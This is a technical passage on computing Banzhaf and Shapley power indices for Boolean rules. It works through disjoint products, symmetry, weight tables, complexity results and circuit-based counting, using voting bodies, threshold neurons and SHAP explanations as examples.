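The relation between the two quantities becomes clearer if we use −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, both for the inputs and for the output. Every Boolean function is then a unique sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient. These are the *Fourier coefficients* of the function. For A(B ∨ C), with 1 for yes and −1 for no, the sum is

f = −1/4 + (3/4)A + (1/4)B + (1/4)C + (1/4)AB + (1/4)AC − (1/4)BC − (1/4)ABC.

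Here, letters written side by side are multiplied as ordinary numbers. The coefficients of A, B and C alone, called the degree-one coefficients, are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. These equal the Banzhaf values.

To see why, take half the change in f as A goes from −1 to 1. Terms without A drop out, and the others lose their A:

3/4 + (1/4)B + (1/4)C − (1/4)BC.

This expression equals 1 where adding A raises the output, −1 where it lowers the output and 0 where it has no effect. Its average over all settings of B and C is therefore A's Banzhaf value. B, C and BC are each 1 in half of the settings and −1 in the other half, so they average to zero and only the 3/4 remains.

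Squaring the expression removes the direction of the flips, so the average of the square is A's influence. When we multiply out the square, the cross terms average to zero, leaving the sum of the squared coefficients, 9/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/4. This equals the Banzhaf value, as it must for a monotone rule. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures of Boolean functions* (2020) gives the general formula, in which an input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients over all sets that contain it. For any input, the Banzhaf value is the average of the expression before squaring.

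The expansion of parity is a single product of all the inputs, with coefficient 1 or −1. Every input appears in that product, so each has influence 1. With two or more inputs, the expansion has no degree-one terms, so every Banzhaf value is 0.

The constant of proportionality depends on the coding. If the output stays 0 or 1 and only the inputs become −1 or 1, all the degree-one coefficients halve, and the Banzhaf value is twice the coefficient. Marichal and Mathonet use this form. They also recall an older result, which holds for real-valued functions too, that the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the least-squares linear fit to f, with 0-or-1 inputs and equal weight on all 2^n settings. The best linear fit to a parity function with two or more inputs is a constant, so its Banzhaf values are all zero. A Banzhaf value measures the part of an input's effect that a linear model could capture,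 while influence also includes what the input does in combination with others.

### The family vote

Rushdi and Rushdi adapt a textbook exercise about a family of two parents and three children, who take a decision only if at least one parent and at least two children support it. With P and Q for the parents and X, Y and Z for the children, the rule is

f = (P ∨ Q)(XY ∨ XZ ∨ YZ).

No choice of weights and quota can reproduce this rule. The coalitions PXY and QYZ both win. Swapping P from the first with Z from the second produces XYZ, which loses because it has no parent, and PQY, which loses because it has only one child. This could not happen under a threshold rule, because the two coalitions would still have a combined weight of at least twice the quota, so at least one of them would reach it.

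Setting P to 1 leaves only the children's condition, and setting P to 0 leaves a function that requires both that condition and Q. These differ when Q is against and at least two children are in favour. There are 1 × 4 = 4 such settings, so each parent has a count of 4. Setting X to 1 leaves (P ∨ Q)(Y ∨ Z), and setting X to 0 leaves (P ∨ Q)YZ. These differ when at least one parent and exactly one of the other two children are in favour. There are 3 × 2 = 6 such settings, so each child has a count of 6.

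The Banzhaf values are therefore 4/16 = 1/4 for a parent and 6/16 = 3/8 for a child. A child's value is higher because the parents' condition is easy to meet, so one parent's support is often redundant, whereas the other two children split half the time and leave the third to decide.

Inequality 51 in the paper, which restates the rule, contains a misprint. It requires at least one child to be in favour, but the correct minimum is two, as in the paper's own formula. A threshold of one would give each parent a count of 7 and each child a count of 3, which reverses the ranking.

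### Why the products should be disjoint

The family's rule is small enough to difference by inspection, but a longer formula needs rules of calculation. The Boolean difference of f ⊕ g is the difference of f XOR the difference of g, so a long XOR can be handled one term at a time. This doesn't work for "or". For example, the difference of x ∨ y with respect to x is ¬y ("not y"), because x matters only when y is 0. Working term by term would give 1 for x and 0 for y, and joining these by "or" would give 1, wrongly making x pivotal whatever the value of y. The correct rule for f ∨ g has three terms and involves the negations of both f and g.

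Rushdi and Rushdi avoid it by first rewriting the formula as an "or" of *disjoint products*, which are products of inputs and negated inputs, no two of which can be true at once. "Or" and XOR then give the same result, since they differ only when both arguments are true. In the small example, x ∨ y becomes x ⊕ (¬x)y. Its difference with respect to x is 1 ⊕ y, or ¬y, which is the correct result.

Disjoint products also make it easy to count the settings that satisfy them. A product that mentions m of the n inputs fixes those m and leaves the others free, so it is true in 2^(n−m) settings. No setting satisfies two of the products, so the total is the sum of their counts. If the products overlapped, we would have to subtract the settings shared by each pair, add back those shared by each triple, and so on. For the family, P ∨ Q becomes P ∨ (¬P)Q, and the children's condition becomes XY ∨ (¬X)YZ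 ∨ X(¬Y)Z. Multiplying these out gives six products.

| Disjoint product | Inputs mentioned | True settings |
|---|---|---|
| P X Y | 3 | 4 |
| P ¬X Y Z | 4 | 2 |
| P X ¬Y Z | 4 | 2 |
| ¬P Q X Y | 4 | 2 |
| ¬P Q ¬X Y Z | 5 | 1 |
| ¬P Q X ¬Y Z | 5 | 1 |
| All six | | 12 |

The exponent has to use the full number of players, including any that have dropped out of the formula. In the European Economic Community of 1958, France, Germany and Italy had weight 4, Belgium and the Netherlands 2, and Luxembourg 1, with a quota of 12. The other five weights are all even, so Luxembourg's single vote could never raise a losing total to 12, and Luxembourg drops out of the simplified formula. Rushdi and Rushdi report counts of 5 for France and 3 for Belgium, which are correct for five players. Including Luxembourg as a sixth player doubles them to 10 and 6, as adding a powerless player always does.

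Differencing can destroy the disjointness that the rewriting created. With respect to X, the children's part becomes Y ⊕ YZ ⊕ (¬Y)Z. Over the four settings of Y and Z, the three terms are true in 2, 1 and 1 settings, which add up to 4, but the whole expression is true in only 2 because Y and YZ overlap. Adding the terms would therefore give each child a count of 12 instead of 6. Rushdi and Rushdi prove that restriction always keeps products disjoint. With X set to 1 the children's part is Y ∨ (¬Y)Z, true in 3 settings, and with X set to 0 it is YZ, true in 1. The difference is 2, and multiplying by the parents' factor of 3 gives 6. For a monotone rule, restricting and subtracting is therefore simpler than forming the XOR. The same is true of Banzhaf values for other Boolean rules, since the subtraction defines them, so the XOR is needed only to compute influence in non-monotone rules.

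Sometimes even the subtraction is unnecessary. A theorem of Harder and colleagues implies that we can read an input's pivotal count directly from the table if every two products still conflict when we ignore that input. The count is then the total number of true settings of the products that mention the input. Flipping the input makes such a product false, and no other product becomes true, because every other product conflicts with that one in another input. The condition holds for Q and Z. The products that mention Q have 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 true settings, and those that mention Z have 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. The condition fails for P, since P X Y and ¬P Q X Y conflict only in P. But by symmetry, P has the same count as Q, and X and Y have the same count as Z.

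### Where the cost lies

Taking the difference requires little computation compared with the rewriting and the counting. Two restricted copies of a formula joined by XOR are at most about twice as long as the original, although Harder and colleagues note that the size of a decision diagram, another way to represent f, can be squared.

The rule f = x₁y₁ ∨ x₂y₂ ∨ … ∨ x₃₀y₃₀ is true when at least one of 30 pairs of inputs is complete. The formula has only 30 products. To make the second product disjoint from the first, we have to specify why the first pair is incomplete. Either x₁ is missing, or x₁ is present and y₁ is missing, so the second product becomes two. The third becomes four and the fourth becomes eight. The doubling continues through the last pair, so the rewritten formula has 2^30 − 1 products, more than a billion.

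However, this count can be found without disjoint products, which are a bad way to represent this rule. The input x₁ is pivotal exactly when y₁ is present and none of the other 29 pairs is complete. Each of those pairs is incomplete in three of its four settings. Because the pairs share no inputs, these numbers can be multiplied, so the Banzhaf count is 3^29 and the Banzhaf value is about 0.00012.

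When the parts of a formula share inputs, there may be no such shortcut. Harder and colleagues cite a proof that computing influence is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody expects to find a method, algebraic or otherwise, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the formula for every formula.

That describes the worst case, but practical formulas can be much easier. Harder and colleagues computed the influence of one variable in formulas derived from standard circuit benchmarks, using an ordinary desktop processor. The largest formula had 1,072 variables and 2,911 clauses, all of which must hold, where each clause is an "or" of inputs and negated inputs. A counting method designed for this format took 0.23 seconds on that formula. Forming the Boolean difference and passing it to a general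 model counter, a program that counts the settings that make a formula true, took 8.6 seconds. A third method, which builds a decision diagram first, exceeded the one-hour limit on a smaller formula with 352 variables.

Most model counters accept only lists of clauses, and the usual conversion into that format adds auxiliary variables that stand for parts of the original formula. The original inputs determine the auxiliary variables, so the number of settings that make the formula true stays the same. But the conversion changes the influences, because flipping an original input by itself can now contradict the auxiliary variables defined from it. Harder and colleagues therefore take the Boolean difference of the original formula first and convert only the result.

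## How much computation does symmetry save?

A rule that treats some of its inputs alike gives many coalitions the same outcome, so one calculation can cover all of them. The extreme case is a *symmetric function*, whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1. A coalition's size then determines its value, as Marichal and Mathonet (2012) point out in *Symmetric Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions with Applications to Influence Indexes*. With 40 inputs, 41 numbers describe the whole function, instead of about a trillion.

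The Boolean difference of a symmetric function is also symmetric. If s of the n − 1 inputs other than x are 1, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the total number of ones from s to s + 1. So x matters exactly when the function's output differs between s and s + 1 ones, which depends only on s. There are C(n − 1, s) settings of the other inputs with s ones, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding these numbers for every s at which the output changes gives the number of settings in which x matters.

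For example, suppose a function of four inputs is 1 when exactly two of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing an input from 0 to 1 raises the output if exactly one of the other three inputs is 1, and lowers it if exactly two are. The Boolean difference count is therefore C(3, 1) + C(3, 2) = 6 out of the 8 settings of the other inputs, so each input has influence 3/4. The Banzhaf value subtracts the falls from the rises, so it is (3 − 3)/8 = 0.

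A *k-of-n rule* says yes when at least k of its n inputs are 1. Its output changes only once, between k − 1 and k ones, so the Banzhaf value of every input is

C(n − 1, k − 1) / 2^(n−1).

For a simple majority among an odd number n of voters, each voter's Banzhaf value, the probability that their vote is pivotal, is close to the square root of 2/(πn). With 11 voters, the exact value is 0.246 and the approximation gives 0.241; with 1,001 voters, both are 0.0252. Each vote is therefore about 10 times less likely to be pivotal in an electorate 100 times larger.

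The value falls much faster as the threshold moves away from the middle. With 100 inputs, an at-least-51 rule gives each input a value of 0.080, and an at-least-67 rule gives it 0.0003, about 256 times less. Rescaled scores don't show this difference, because they are 1/100 under both rules. Rushdi and Rushdi remark that the rescaled scores follow from symmetry alone, and that the formulas are mainly useful as building blocks for rules with partial symmetry.

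### Groups of interchangeable inputs

In the family vote, the two parents are interchangeable and so are the three children, but a parent and a child are not. So the outcome depends only on how many parents and how many children are in favour. In general, if there are g groups of interchangeable inputs, with sizes n₁, …, n_g, there are (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_g + 1) combinations of counts to consider.

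To compute the Banzhaf value of a player in the first group, we go through every combination of counts s₁, …, s_g, where s_i is the number of other players from group i in the coalition. For each combination, we find how much the output changes when the first group's count rises from s₁ to s₁ + 1, and multiply that change by the number of coalitions with those counts, C(n₁ − 1, s₁) × C(n₂, s₂) × … × C(n_g, s_g). We then add up the results and divide by 2^(n−1). The output doesn't have to be yes or no. The method also works for Shapley values, because each combination fixes the coalition's size and therefore its Shapley weight.

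The saving depends on the number of groups. For 60 inputs in groups of equal size, it looks like this:

| Groups | Size of each | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 61 |
| 2 | 30 | 961 |
| 3 | 20 | 9,261 |
| 6 | 10 | about 1.8 million |
| 12 | 5 | about 2.2 billion |
| 20 | 3 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 60 | 1 | about 1.2 × 10^18 |

With n inputs in g groups, the number of combinations is at most (n/g + 1)^g, which is polynomial in n when g is fixed. If all the inputs differ, each is its own group and there are 2^n combinations, so symmetry saves no computation.

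In a threshold rule, players with equal weights are interchangeable. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, show that computing Banzhaf values for a rule with n players and k different weights takes on the order of n^k steps. The weights don't have to be whole numbers, because the method only compares totals with the quota.

The 535 members of the US Congress can form about 10^161 coalitions. If members of the same chamber are interchangeable, only the number in favour in each chamber matters, which leaves 101 × 436 = 44,036 cases. Rushdi and Rushdi use a model they admit is oversimplified, which ignores the President and Vice-President and requires a simple majority in each chamber. A senator is pivotal when exactly 50 of the other 99 senators and at least 218 of the 435 representatives are in favour. Because the chambers share no members, the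 coalitions that meet each condition can be counted separately and the two counts multiplied. A senator's Banzhaf value is 2.26 times a representative's in this model.

The ratio falls to 1.06 if both chambers need two-thirds majorities, as they do to override a presidential veto. Under simple majorities, a given senator is pivotal in 8.6% of the coalitions that can pass the Senate, and a given representative in 3.8% of those that can pass the House. Under two-thirds majorities, the shares are 36% and 34%, because nearly all the coalitions that reach two-thirds do so narrowly.

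Much of the computational saving in the switching-algebra papers comes from symmetry, and Rushdi and Rushdi call their technique "basically an enumeration method". The two examples in their first paper are voting systems with six and nine variables. The later examples are also voting bodies, and none of the papers includes a test on a learned model.

One of Rushdi and Rushdi's examples has no groups of equally weighted voters to exploit. In the Scottish Parliament of 2007, five parties and one independent member had weights 47, 46, 17, 16, 2 and 1, with a quota of 65. They rewrite this rule as eight disjoint products and get pivotal counts of 18, 14, 10, 6, 6 and 2 out of 32 coalitions of the other voters. The party with 2 seats is pivotal as often as the party with 16. Eight products are easy to handle, but most learned models have far more than six inputs, and they are more like this case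 than like Congress.

### The Security Council under both indices

In the United Nations Security Council, again ignoring abstentions, a resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. The 32,768 coalitions reduce to 6 × 11 = 66 combinations of permanent and elected member counts.

A permanent member is pivotal when the other four permanent members and at least four elected members are in favour. The ten elected members form 1,024 coalitions, of which 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have fewer than four members, so a permanent member is pivotal in 848 cases. An elected member is pivotal when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour, which happens in C(9, 3) = 84 cases. Both counts are out of the 2^14 = 16,384 possible coalitions of the other 14 members.

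Voting theorists call the Shapley value of a yes-or-no rule the *Shapley–Shubik index*. Each of the 84 coalitions in which an elected member is pivotal has eight members, and therefore a Shapley weight of 8! × 6!/15! = 1/45,045. An elected member's index is 84/45,045, or about 0.0019. The indices sum to 1 by efficiency, and the permanent members share the rest equally, so each has an index of about 0.196.

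| | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf count | 848 | 84 | 10 to 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.052 | 0.0051 | 10 to 1 |
| Rescaled Banzhaf score | 0.167 | 0.0165 | 10 to 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 105 to 1 |

The ratios differ because only permanent members can be pivotal for very large coalitions, which count for more in the Shapley–Shubik index than in the Banzhaf count. The coalition of all 14 other members is one of 848 in a permanent member's Banzhaf count, but it supplies a third of that member's Shapley–Shubik index. The 56 coalitions with at least eight elected members make up 7% of the Banzhaf count and 75% of the Shapley–Shubik index.

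Straffin's result implies that 10 to 1 is the right ratio if countries vote independently, and that 105 to 1 is closer if their support for resolutions rises and falls together. The choice of index therefore matters a great deal here, even though both indices rank the members in the same order. The same would be true of a classifier with five mandatory checks and ten optional ones, at least four of which must pass.

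### Counting coalitions by total weight

If a threshold rule gives every player a different weight, there are no groups to exploit. But whether a player is pivotal depends only on the total weight of the coalition it joins, so we can count all coalitions with the same total together. When the weights are small whole numbers, there are few possible totals. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, does this by *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. For a rule with quota q, the steps are:

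1. Make a table with an entry for each total from 0 to q − 1. Set the entry for 0 to 1, for the empty coalition, and the others to 0.
2. Take the players one at a time. For a player of weight w, go from the highest total down to w, and add to each entry x the entry for x − w. Working downwards ensures that no coalition includes the same player twice.
3. To take a player of weight w back out, go upwards from w, and subtract from each entry x the already corrected entry for x − w.
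4. Add up the corrected entries from q − w to q − 1. These are the totals that miss the quota without the player and reach it with the player, so the sum is the player's Banzhaf count.

For the rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], the table fills up as follows.

| Total weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After weight 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After weight 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
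| After weight 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight 4 taken out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The player with weight 4 is pivotal when the other players' weights total from 2 to 5, so its count is 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5. Taking out each of the other players in turn gives counts of 3, 3 and 1, so the players with weights 3 and 2 have equal power.

Filling the table takes about n × q additions, and removing each player takes at most q more. This saves no work for the Scottish Parliament, whose table would have 65 entries when there are only 64 coalitions to list. It saves work when the quota is much smaller than 2^n.

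Kurz applied the method to the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, and knew of no earlier exact calculation for it. The board had 188 members, with a total weight of 3,572,928 in 2016. Major decisions need 85% of the votes, so Kurz saved time by counting down from the full coalition, which requires a table for only the top 15% of totals. The counts are too large for 64-bit arithmetic, so Kurz computed their remainders after division by three large primes and recovered the full numbers from those remainders.

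For threshold rules, Banzhaf values are faster to compute than Shapley–Shubik indices. All 188 Banzhaf values took less than 3 seconds, while the Shapley–Shubik indices took almost 7 minutes. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the table needs a separate entry for each combination of total weight and size. Kurz estimates that for a body with 1,000 members and weights of similar magnitude, computing the Banzhaf values would take about 8 minutes and the Shapley–Shubik indices 4 days.

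With the 85% quota, the United States and Japan had almost the same Banzhaf power, although the United States had 23% of the weight and Japan had 9%. Coalitions that reach 85% usually do so narrowly, and would fail if either country left.

Kakimura and Terai (2025) give a newer, faster algorithm in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*. They treat the table as the coefficients of a polynomial, the product of (1 + x^w) over all the players' weights w, and compute this product with the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to multiply polynomials. Computing all the Banzhaf values then takes on the order of n + q log q steps, compared with n × q for the table method, and computing the Shapley–Shubik indices takes on the order of n × q log q. These figures count each addition as one step, even though the numbers can have n binary digits. Kakimura and Terai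 divide by 2^n instead of 2^(n−1), so their Banzhaf index is half the Banzhaf value.

### Why large weights are hard

These running times are *pseudo-polynomial*, which means they are polynomial in the size of the quota but not in its number of digits. A quota of a billion has ten digits, but the table needs a billion entries, and each further digit makes the table ten times longer.

Probably no method avoids this growth for all threshold rules. Computing the Banzhaf count for these rules is #P-complete, and so is computing the Shapley–Shubik index, or the influence of an input in an arbitrary formula. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, credit the Banzhaf result to Prasad and Kelly (1990), in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games*. Deng and Papadimitriou proved the Shapley–Shubik result in 1994.

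The Banzhaf result follows from the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to a target T. To turn this into a voting problem, we create one player for each number, with that number as its weight. We then add a player with weight 1 and set the quota to T + 1. The added player is pivotal exactly when the others in the coalition have a total weight of T, so its Banzhaf count is the number of subsets that add up to T. A fast method for computing Banzhaf counts would therefore also be a fast method for counting subset sums, which is known to be #P-complete.

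The same construction shows that it is hard even to tell whether a player has any power, because the added player has power only if at least one subset adds up to T. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that deciding which of two threshold rules gives a player more power is essentially as hard as counting.

Banzhaf values can sometimes be computed quickly even when the weights are large. In the rule [22; 18, 9, 4, 2, 1], each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones. Sorting the coalitions by total weight therefore puts them in the same order as binary numbers, so we can count how many fall below any total without listing them. Aziz and Paterson report that computing all the Banzhaf values of such a rule with n weights takes only about n steps, but they also prove that the problem becomes hard again if each weight only has to exceed the sum of the weights two or more places below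 it.

For arbitrary weights, the fastest exact method that Aziz and Paterson cite takes on the order of n² × 2^(n/2) steps. It splits the players into two halves and lists the total weight of every coalition within each half. For each total in one half, it counts the totals in the other half that would make a given player pivotal. With 60 players, each half has about a billion coalitions, compared with about 10^18 for all the players. The method is feasible at that size but not with 120 players.

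### A single artificial neuron

A neuron with a hard cut-off and inputs of 0 or 1 is a threshold rule, except that some of its weights may be negative. If every weight is 1 or −1, it becomes a k-of-n rule once we flip the inputs with negative weights.

Suppose a neuron has nine inputs, five with weight 1 and four with weight −1, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 1. Replacing each negatively weighted input x with 1 − x adds 4 to both the sum and the cut-off, so the neuron now outputs 1 when at least five of the nine inputs are 1. Each input then has a Banzhaf value of C(8, 4)/2^8 = 70/256, or about 0.27. Flipping an input back only reverses the sign of its value, so the original inputs with weight 1 have a value of about 0.27 and those with weight −1 have a value of about −0.27.

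This shortcut depends on the Banzhaf value's equal weights. Take a neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a cut-off of 2, which outputs 1 only for the input (1, 1, 0). Its Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4, but its Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. Flipping an input changes the coalition sizes, which determine the Shapley weights. We can still compute the Shapley values quickly by treating the positive and negative inputs as two groups.

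Ordinary training produces real-valued weights, and any two of them would be equal only by coincidence. Every input then forms its own group, so counting by groups saves nothing. The weight table doesn't help directly either, because the totals are not whole numbers. Kurz notes that any threshold rule can be reproduced exactly with whole-number weights, but those numbers can be far too large for a table.

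Rounding the weights, the obvious remedy, can change the rule. Suppose the weights are 0.50, 0.34 and 0.33 and the cut-off is 0.84. The output is 1 only if the first two inputs are both 1, so the Banzhaf values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Rounded to one decimal place, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.8. The output is now 1 only if the first input and at least one of the others are 1. The values become 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the third input, which had no effect before, now has as much influence as the second.

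Finer rounding makes such errors rarer. If we round n weights to the nearest multiple of d, each coalition's total changes by at most nd/2, so rounding can change the outcome only for coalitions whose totals are within about nd/2 of the cut-off. But the table grows in proportion to 1/d. The resulting values are exact for the rounded neuron, but they only approximate the original neuron's values.

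Rounding adds no error if the neuron already runs on rounded weights. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs of 0 or 1 and whole-number weights between −127 and 127, as when a model stores each weight in 8 bits. Once the inputs with negative weights are flipped, the total weight is at most 127,000, so the table needs at most 127 million additions. That is fewer additions than the IMF calculation would need with a table counted up from zero, although the numbers being added are longer.

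Explaining a single prediction is harder if the inputs can take any value, because the feature weights in the resulting game are usually not whole numbers, even if the neuron's own weights are. Each feature's weight in that game is its weight in the neuron times the difference between its actual value and a fixed baseline value.

A smooth output, such as a probability, is easier to handle. If the neuron outputs g(x) for a weighted sum x, adding an input of weight w to a coalition with total x changes the output by g(x + w) − g(x). We multiply this change by the number of coalitions of the other inputs with total x, sum over all totals, and divide by 2^(n−1). The only extra work is extending the table from totals below the cut-off to every possible total.

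The table method needs much more computation when several threshold tests apply to the same inputs. Kurz extends it to rules that require a coalition to pass several weighted votes at once, with one table entry for each combination of totals. Two votes with quotas of 1,000 need about a million entries, and ten such votes need about 10^30, so the method scales poorly to networks of many neurons.

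## When can pivotal cases be counted on a Boolean circuit?

The table method works because a threshold rule depends on a single total. Other rules need *compilation*, which rewrites the formula once into a form that makes counting easy. This form is usually a *Boolean circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes the variables as inputs and ends in one output gate. On a suitable circuit, a count takes one pass over the gates, even when there are too many coalitions to list.

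### Two properties that make counting easy

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, give the example of a circuit that decides whether a conference accepts a paper. The paper must follow the guidelines (G). It must also have either a deep theoretical result (D) or both a new framework (N) and nice applications (A). With ∧ for "and", the circuit is

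G ∧ (D ∨ (¬D ∧ N ∧ A)).

Removing ¬D would not change any decision, but it would make the count wrong. We count by computing the share of input settings at which each gate outputs 1, starting from the inputs, which each have a share of 1/2. A NOT gate turns a share p into 1 − p.

An AND gate is *decomposable* if no two of its inputs depend on the same variable. Its inputs are then independent, so we can multiply their shares. An OR gate is *deterministic* if no setting makes two of its inputs 1 at once, so we can add their shares. In the example, ¬D ∧ N ∧ A has a share of 1/8, and the OR gate has 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The whole circuit has 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16, so it accepts 5 of the 16 possible papers.

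Without these properties, the same arithmetic gives wrong answers. If we drop ¬D, the OR gate's inputs overlap, and adding their shares gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 instead of 5/8. We could also write the same condition as (D ∨ N) ∧ (D ∨ A). Each bracket has a share of 3/4, and multiplying the shares gives 9/16, which is wrong because both brackets depend on D.

A *decision diagram* is a circuit of this kind in another notation. Each node tests one variable and branches two ways, and every path ends at yes or no. Written with gates, a node that tests x is (x ∧ one branch) ∨ (¬x ∧ the other branch). The OR is deterministic because x cannot be both 1 and 0, and the ANDs are decomposable as long as no path tests the same variable twice. Each node's share is the average of its two branches' shares.

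An "or" of disjoint products is also a deterministic, decomposable circuit, but a very flat one. Adding layers can make the circuit much smaller. The rule with 30 pairs of inputs needs over a billion disjoint products, but we can write it as ¬(¬(x₁y₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬(x₃₀y₃₀)). This circuit has 62 gates, and every AND is decomposable because the pairs share no inputs.

### Every Banzhaf value in two passes

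A variable's Banzhaf count is the difference between two model counts, one with the variable set to true and one with it set to false. A deterministic, decomposable circuit keeps both properties when an input is fixed, so each count takes one upward pass. Computing the values for 1,000 variables this way takes 2,000 passes.

Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering*, reduce this to one upward and one downward pass for all variables together. Suppose each input x is 1 with its own probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the circuit outputs 1 is then

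p × (probability if x is 1) + (1 − p) × (probability if x is 0).

Its derivative with respect to p is the difference between the two probabilities in brackets. If every other input has probability 1/2, all coalitions of the others are equally likely, so this difference is x's Banzhaf value.

The downward pass computes all these derivatives by the chain rule, as backpropagation does in a neural network. The output gate starts with a derivative of 1. An AND gate passes each input the gate's derivative multiplied by the shares of the other inputs. A deterministic OR gate passes its derivative on unchanged, and a NOT gate reverses the sign.

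| Part of the circuit | Share, from the upward pass | Derivative, from the downward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 5/16 | 1 |
| G | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| OR gate | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| D, directly below the OR gate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ¬D ∧ N ∧ A | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| ¬D | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| D, below the NOT gate | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| N | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 |

D appears twice, so we add its two derivatives to get 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. A direct count gives the same value, because D is pivotal when G is present and N and A are not both present, which happens in 3 of the 8 settings of the other inputs. The other Banzhaf values are 5/8 for G and 1/8 each for N and A.

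This method does not give influence for a rule that isn't monotone. To calculate influence, we would also need to know how often f(x=1) and f(x=0) are both true, but an AND gate joining them would not be decomposable because they depend on the same variables.

### What Shapley values add to the cost

Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so a single share per gate is not enough to compute Shapley values. In the example, G is pivotal for one coalition of size 1, three of size 2 and one of size 3. The Shapley weights for these sizes are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which gives G a Shapley value of 7/12.

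Computing Shapley values this way generally requires each gate to store a separate count of satisfying assignments for each possible number of ones. An AND gate must then combine each count from one input with each count from another. Abramovich and colleagues show that, on the tree-shaped circuits they use, all the Banzhaf values can be computed in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Their bound for the Shapley values is n² times larger, where n is the number of variables.

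Using the random arrival times that describe semivalues can reduce the extra factor to about n. If every input is 1 with probability t instead of 1/2, D's derivative is t − t³. At t = 1/2 this is the Banzhaf value, 3/8, and its average over all t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, 1/4. With n variables, the derivative is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n different points determine it. Running the two passes once at each of n values of t therefore determines the polynomial for every input, and averaging each polynomial over t gives that input's exact Shapley value.

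### Which theorems cover the Banzhaf value

Most of the theory concerns the *SHAP score*, the Shapley value of a feature in one prediction when absent features are drawn at random. Arenas and colleagues prove that the SHAP score can be computed in polynomial time on deterministic, decomposable circuits if the features are binary and independent. Dropping either determinism or decomposability makes the problem #P-hard.

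Van den Broeck and colleagues give a more general theorem in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020). For any class of classifiers, again with independent features, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. The independence assumption is a serious limitation because most real data has correlated features, such as height and weight.

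Both theorems are stated for Shapley weights only, but a Banzhaf version of the SHAP score is easier to compute. Because it averages over all coalitions equally, each other feature keeps its actual value with probability 1/2 and is otherwise drawn at random. If each feature is 1 in half the population, the probability that a feature is 1 after this step is 3/4 if it is 1 in the input being explained and 1/4 if it is 0. We run the two passes with these probabilities and multiply each feature's derivative by its actual value minus its population average. For a paper with G, D and A but not N, the scores are about 0.40 for G, 0.30 for D, 0.02 for A and −0.07 for N.

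Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023), in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, drop the probabilities and treat the Boolean function itself as the game. They prove that computing Shapley values is as hard as model counting, up to a polynomial factor, for any class of functions closed under *OR-substitution*. A class is closed in this sense if replacing each variable of a function in the class with an "or" of new variables, possibly none, gives another function in the class. Deterministic, decomposable circuits meet this condition if we allow a polynomial-time rewriting.

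OR-substitution recovers the counts for each size from plain model counts. If we replace every variable with an "or" of m copies, each 1 in an original setting can arise in 2^m − 1 ways, since at least one copy must be 1, and each 0 in only one way, since all the copies must be 0. A true setting with k ones therefore becomes (2^m − 1)^k true settings. Model counts for n + 1 different values of m give n + 1 linear equations, which determine how many true settings have each size.

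Kara and colleagues' theorem covers only the Shapley value, but the corresponding result for the Banzhaf value has a short proof. We can compute a Banzhaf count from two model counts, as long as fixing a variable keeps the function in the class. Conversely, we can add a new player z and use the rule f ∧ z. Since z is pivotal exactly where f is true, its Banzhaf count is the model count of f.

*Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (Karmakar, Monet and colleagues, 2024) covers both values directly. In its setting, each player takes part in the game with some probability, and the problem is to compute a player's expected score. The ordinary scores are the special case in which every player is certain to take part. If the score's weights are quick to compute, as they are for Shapley and Banzhaf, computing the expected score is no harder, up to a polynomial factor, than computing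 the probability that the function is true. Unlike the Shapley theorem of Kara and colleagues, this result does not require the class to be closed under OR-substitution.

### The difficulty moves to compiling

All these methods assume that we already have the circuit. Counting on the circuit is fast, so a compiler that was fast for every formula would make model counting fast too, which nobody expects. So compilation must sometimes be slow or produce a circuit too large to store.

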